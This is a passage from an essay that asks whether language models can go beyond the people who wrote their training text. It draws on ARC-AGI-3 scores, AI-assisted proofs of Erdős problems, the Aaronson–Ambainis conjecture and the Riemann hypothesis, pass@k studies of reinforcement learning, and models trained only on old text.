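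Limited memory was part of the problem. Models were normally given only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the whole history, its score rose from 41 to 56 per cent. Repeating common opinion is an unlikely explanation for the remaining failures, because the model mostly ran the right tests but had trouble combining the results.

Progress has been faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no instructions or stated goal, so players have to work out how each game works and what counts as winning. When the games came out in March 2026, people scored 100 per cent and the leading models scored 0.26 per cent, according to ARC Prize (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent by September. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 per cent, though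 only with a special test setup.

Some of the improvement may come from practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes results for Claude Opus 5 on a private set of puzzle games. On a game with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move, so it seems more likely to have recognized them than discovered them. On another game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8.

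### What survives of the original argument

Yiu and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning systems, which act and learn from what happens, might come closer to seeking the truth than language models do. But the two reinforcement learning systems they tried on the blicket machine were very limited, even after far more training than a child needs.

Developers have since combined the two approaches in reasoning models such as GPT-5, which also learn from verifiable rewards. GPT-5's success with the nexiom machine therefore doesn't refute the claim that text alone is insufficient. The results for DeepSeek's two models also support that claim, because the reasoning model solved 32 of its 48 machines and the ordinary chat model only 12. But a reasoning model also writes out more working before each test, which may help regardless of how it was trained. To tell these explanations apart, somebody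 would have to give the same machine to a base model and to versions of that model with different post-training.

The tool task is harder to reconcile with the argument. GPT-4o came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, and as far as outsiders know, its post-training relied mainly on human examples and ratings. Yiu and colleagues say that training on human feedback may count as transmission. Yet GPT-4o did about as well as people on new problems like the ones Yiu and colleagues designed. Their prediction about choosing unusual tools therefore seems to have failed even if that training counts as transmission, although they may be right about cases like the cucumber.

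The distinction between transmission and truth-seeking is still useful, but it now separates two ways of using a language model rather than models from people. A chatbot that answers from memory can only draw on what its training left in its weights, including any mistakes. If the same model can run tests and read the results, its answer can depend on the thing it is testing. Nothing in GPT-5's training text could have revealed which two of the four objects were nexioms, so GPT-5 had to find out by testing the machine. This is evidence against the ceiling claim, but only modest evidence, because most people could find out the same thing in a dozen tests.

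GPT-5 may well have learned experimental methods, such as changing one thing at a time, from text, but human scientists also learn much of their method from other people. Yiu and colleagues also emphasise that children are curious and explore without instructions, and there is less evidence that language models do this. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to testing it because its games have no stated goal, but even there someone has asked the model to play.

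## Proofs and discoveries that were not in the training text

Problems that people have tried and failed to solve are a harder test of the ceiling claim than the nexiom machine, and the training text can't contain their answers. Mathematics has many such problems, and computers can check the solutions, but the best-known false alarm also came from mathematics.

### Ten solutions that already existed

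The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom began cataloguing them on a website in 2023. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* counts 1,217 problems there, 652 of them unsolved. Some were so unclear that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, reported that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. But on the website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists Erdős problems, "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder reported, and Weil deleted his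 post.

The episode is not evidence against the ceiling claim, since other people had already solved the problems. It also shows that a literature search is necessary before calling a result new. Over the following months, AI tools helped settle about 100 Erdős problems, mostly through searches like GPT-5's. In many other cases, models combined published theorems.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus attempted 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, including two that had been open for 56 years, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. The system had to write out every step in a formal language, so it could not succeed by citing a paper. It might still have translated an obscure proof that everyone else had missed. That possibility is easier to rule out when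 the problem is famous and specialists have worked on it for years.

### Bits that matter

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is a problem of this kind. Quantum computers can answer some questions with exponentially fewer looks at the input than ordinary computers need. The best-known examples rely on a guarantee about the input. Peter Shor's factoring method, for instance, looks for the period of a sequence that is certain to repeat, whereas almost no random sequence repeats. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a statement about polynomials which implies that, for yes-or-no questions, exponential speed-ups need a guarantee of this sort. Aaronson raised the problem in a 2008 lecture, and it stayed open until Turturean (2026) settled it in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*.

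If a quantum algorithm looks at its input T times, the probability p that it answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The influence of a bit measures how much flipping it changes p:

influence of bit i = average over all inputs of (p(input) − p(input with bit i flipped))²

The conjecture is that if p has a low degree and varies noticeably from input to input, at least one bit has a noticeable influence. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one on most inputs by looking up the most influential bit, working out the remaining polynomial, and repeating until that polynomial is nearly constant.

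The conjecture would be false without the condition about degree. In a vote among 101 people who each toss a coin, a given voter decides the result only if the other 100 split evenly, which happens about 8 per cent of the time. With 10,001 voters, the figure is 0.8 per cent. No single voter matters much in a large election, although the result is as uncertain as it could be. This example does not contradict the conjecture, because the polynomial for a large majority vote has a high degree.

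Turturean proves that when p has variance V and degree d, some bit has an influence of at least (V/d)⁷. The earlier bounds for general polynomials shrank exponentially with the degree. When d is 100, d⁷ is 10¹⁴, while 2ᵈ is about 10³⁰.

### A price for every bit

*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) explains the proof for other specialists. Its central tool is a fractional certificate, which gives each bit of a given input a weight. If flipping a set of bits changes the output, the weights of those bits must add up to at least the size of the change. The size of the certificate is the sum of all its weights.

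For example, the AND function of two bits outputs 1 only when both bits are 1. On the input 11, flipping either bit changes the output, so each bit needs a weight of 1 and the total is 2. On 01, only flipping the first bit changes the output, so that bit needs a weight of 1 and the second needs none. On 10, only the second bit needs a weight of 1. On 00, the output changes only if both bits flip, so each can have a weight of one half, for a total of 1.

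The new result connects these prices to influence. For any function that outputs 0 or 1 and is not constant,

largest influence ≥ 4 × (average of 1/cost over outputs of 1) × (average of 1/cost over outputs of 0)

Both averages are over all inputs, and inputs with the other output count as zero. In the example, the right-hand side is 4 × (1/4 × 1/2) × (3/4 × 1) = 3/8. The true influence of each bit is 1/2, because flipping it matters exactly when the other bit is 1.

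Agarwal and Ben-David had already shown that a bounded polynomial of degree d has, at every input, a list of weights whose total is at most a constant times d². To apply the inequality to a polynomial, one first converts the polynomial into a yes-or-no function that tells whether its value exceeds some threshold. Blanc and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody had proved the inequality even for the simpler case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

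### Three days of work by many copies

Turturean works at a startup called Physical Superintelligence. He chose the problem and built a system in which many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model worked together. Some looked for existing ideas, and others proposed new ones, combined and tested them, or supervised the rest. The system wrote its first complete proof on the third day. Turturean then asked it to continue with related problems, and it improved the exponent from 22 to 11 and then to 7. A model drafted the paper, and Turturean edited it.

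The timeline in Turturean's paper shows the system working backwards from a goal. The copies first collected older results, including a lemma by David Reimer, and set out to find a version of them for fractional certificates. The inequality linking price and influence was the first main statement they proposed, but they proved it only after two others that they proposed later.

The published literature would have misled a system that merely followed it. A proof announced in 2019 failed and its authors withdrew it. In 2023 Lovett and Zhang proposed a plan that depended on an unproved conjecture about sets of inputs, but Turturean's paper gives a counterexample to the conjecture as they stated it. The new proof keeps their idea of cutting the polynomial at thresholds, but uses a different inequality in place of the conjectured one.

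Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepted the result. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent versions of the checker found no gaps or added assumptions in the four final theorems. People still had to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the published conjecture, because a checker can't detect a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

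On 10 November, four days after the company announced the proof, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gave a shorter proof by a different route. It took only one thing from Turturean, a special case of the inequality about price and influence. Aaronson thinks the original proof is correct but doesn't fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

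This is strong evidence against the ceiling claim. The proof was not in the training text, experts had looked for one for years, and at least one of its steps was new to them. People chose the problem and designed the system, but according to Turturean, the models produced the mathematical statements.

### Hundreds of results in October, and the Riemann hypothesis

A single success might be luck, or the best of thousands of unreported attempts. OpenAI's release of October 2026 is more informative because the number of attempts is known. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, reports that the company tried an internal model on about 4,000 open problems and published 372 papers, a success rate of roughly one in eleven. Each solved problem took about three hours of computing on average. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706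 results, perhaps because some papers contain several. Not every paper came with a Lean certificate, and a sign error invalidated a reported advance on the Hodge conjecture.

One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large systems of simple equations. The conjecture is that even when some solution satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1 per cent is as hard as the hardest problems in a class called NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, studied the proof closely and says its main innovation is a new code, a way of writing information with built-in redundancy. In a message that Aaronson quotes, she calls it "some alien craziness" compared with the codes specialists already used. She still suspects that a more natural code might also work.

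The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some at negative even numbers. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how many prime numbers there are up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof developed with an internal version of Claude. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives its size as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof on 21 November.

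Alpöge contributed more to this proof than Turturean did to the other. Over about six weeks, he steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions one step that Alpöge credits to Claude, choosing the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem*.

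A person may have reached the same result. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Mathematicians are still reading it. If the draft is correct, the Riemann hypothesis is a poor example of a model doing what no person could. The model's result would still count against the ceiling claim, because that claim is about the people who wrote the training text, and Masullo had shown his draft to other mathematicians but had not published it.

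### One valid proof in a thousand

Low temperature can lift a model above the players it imitates, but only where the right move is already the most common choice. A checker removes that condition. Suppose that a model produces a valid proof once in a thousand attempts. A vote among its attempts would almost never pick the valid one. If a program checks each attempt and keeps whatever passes, the chance of success within 5,000 attempts is

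1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3 per cent

AlphaProof Nexus builds on earlier attempts instead of making each one independently. Its language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes some steps in Lean, the checker returns error messages, and the model uses them in its next attempt. The full system has other components, including a separate program trained on olympiad problems. But a version with only the language model and the checker also solved all nine Erdős problems, though at greater cost on the hardest ones.

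Training with verifiable rewards also uses a checker. It raises the average reward J, where reward(x, y) is 1 if the checker accepts answer y to problem x and 0 otherwise:

J = average over problems x and sampled answers y of reward(x, y)

Unlike the cross-entropy loss, this formula contains no human text, so an answer earns nothing for sounding like the web.

A simplified calculation shows how this training affects a rare answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 1 per cent of the time and a popular wrong answer 99 per cent of the time, and rewarding the right answer multiplies its odds by ten in each round of training. Its probability rises to 9 per cent after one round, 50 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three. The strict truth claim therefore fails for models trained in this way, at least on questions that a program can check, because the training makes correct answers more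 likely even if they were rare at first. If the model never gives the right answer, however, there is nothing to reward, and its probability stays at zero.

### Does the training add anything?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this limit matters a great deal in practice. They compared models before and after training with verifiable rewards, using a measure called pass@k. A model passes a problem if at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

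pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Researchers don't know p, so they usually sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the sample include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Which of two models ranks higher can depend on the measure. On a test with two problems, a base model might solve one in 20 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. Training might then raise the first figure to 90 per cent but lower the second to zero.

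| Attempts allowed | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and other models on programming and on questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

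This result could have come from lucky guesses, since a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school problems it had solved. In 24 of 25 cases, at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. They conclude that this kind of training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had, but does not teach it new kinds. Training on a stronger model's worked answers, however, did extend what a model could solve.

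*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its base model can do. A curriculum arranges the training problems in a planned order, often from easy to hard. This might help because a model that never solves a hard problem may start to solve it occasionally once it has become reliable at easier ones, and training can then reward those correct solutions.

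The distinction between adding abilities and making existing ones more likely is also hard to maintain for long arguments. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step proof right 10 per cent of the time, it would complete the proof about once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raised each step to 80 per cent, the model would succeed about once in 87 attempts. The trained model could then prove something that the base model never would in practice, even though no single step is new. Yue and colleagues accept that success after an astronomical number of attempts would not demonstrate ability, since random typing would also eventually produce a proof, but they point out that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts. However, they used school, competition and programming problems. Testing whether their result extends to open research problems would require giving such problems to the base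 version of a 2026 model, with the same checker and computing time as the finished model.

Yue and colleagues' result concerns a limit set by the base model. Even if it holds for every model, it doesn't support the ceiling claim, which concerns a limit set by the people who wrote the training text. A base model can sample a proof that none of those people wrote, and a checker can identify it.

### Where an idea came from

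A proof can be missing from the literature even though its main idea appears in a lecture note or an obscure paper. Anyone can search OLMo's training text for such an idea, but the companies behind the strongest models do not publish theirs, so outsiders have to rely on records of how a proof came about.

The mathematician Johannes Schmitt has tried to make such records complete. In December 2025 Schmitt published a proof that GPT-5 had found without human help, and labelled every paragraph as written by a person or by AI, with links to the prompts and conversations. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that the proof used techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry than the usual methods. Readers can't tell from the labels whether GPT-5's training text included someone else's attempt to use those techniques on a similar problem.

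A model trained only on text from before a discovery can't have read about it, so a correct account of the discovery would have to be the model's own work. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes the largest such model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including newspapers, patents and court decisions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that Talkie, when asked about the future, described a second world war as unlikely and 2026 as a world of steamships and penny novels.

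Other projects use different cut-off dates. Researchers at the University of Zurich trained the Ranke-4B models on 80 billion tokens, with cut-offs in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, as daily.dev reports. SourceForge's *History LLMs* describes these models as "aggregate witnesses" to the writing of their time, which is close to the statistical gist view. The most interesting cut-off is that of Hugging Face's *GPT-1905*, whose training text ends just before Albert Einstein published special relativity. The model has learned Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, which supplied much of the mathematics that Einstein reinterpreted.

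If GPT-1905 could be led from Lorentz's work to relativity without hints, that would be very clean evidence of novelty. Results so far cover the models' knowledge and outlook, not discoveries. A failure would mean little, because GPT-1905 has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 40 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the amount used for Llama 3.1 405B. A modern model that small would be unlikely to make a discovery in physics either. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* describes a fairer comparison, using a second model with the same design and amount of training computation but without the restriction to old text. If both models have a skill, it can't depend on having been trained on modern text about it.

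According to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, Talkie's chat version learned after pretraining partly from scores given by another language model. If the scoring model was trained on modern text, its scores could pass on modern preferences or even hints about later events. A test of whether such models can make discoveries should therefore use the base version, or post-training in which a program checks the answers.

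### Is recombination still aggregation?

Someone who agrees with Farrell and Shalizi that models are coarse-grainings can accept all of these proofs by arguing that mathematicians had already published the methods and the models only combined them. There is good evidence for this. In October OpenAI's model proved a weaker result called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. "It uses a lot of things that people had toyed with," says Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Turturean likewise credits earlier work by Reimer, Lovett and Zhang, and several others.

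We can estimate how much of a new combination of known results comes from what people wrote. Suppose a proof needs six known results, in the right order, out of a thousand that might be relevant. There are 1,000⁶ = 10¹⁸ possible sequences, so picking the right one takes about 60 bits of information. If a model finds it within a million attempts, its training must have supplied about 40 of those bits by making promising combinations more likely. The statistical gist view explains these 40 bits well, because one can learn by reading which tools tend to suit which problems. The other 20 bits came from checking the attempts, and nobody had written them down. If the model was also trained on verifiable rewards, some of the 40 bits came from checks made during training.

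A more serious weakness of the defence is that it applies equally well to human mathematics. Lovett and Zhang built their plan from fractional certificates and Michel Talagrand's inequality. If combining known methods counts as aggregation, most mathematicians are aggregators too, and calling a model an aggregator no longer implies that it can't discover anything. Defenders who use the word to claim that models have a limit have to say in advance what a model could do to exceed it.

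A useful intermediate theorem that specialists didn't have, such as the inequality about price and influence, could count as evidence against the aggregate view. The code in the Unique Games proof is a new mathematical object, but Moshkovitz describes it as a known code with an added test, so a defender of the aggregate view could call it another combination. If a model trained only on text from before a discovery reached the same result, that would be harder to explain away, because nobody could suspect that the model had read about it.

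Defenders could also fall back on a narrower claim, that models combine existing concepts but never introduce one that changes a field. The Riemann hypothesis may test this. In March 2026, eight months before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unlinked areas. The narrower claim would be refuted by a new type of mathematics but not by a new connection. Keating's first impression is that the ideas are "completely different" from those in the quasi-Riemann proof, but nobody has yet understood all 17 million lines, so nobody can say which of the two they contain.
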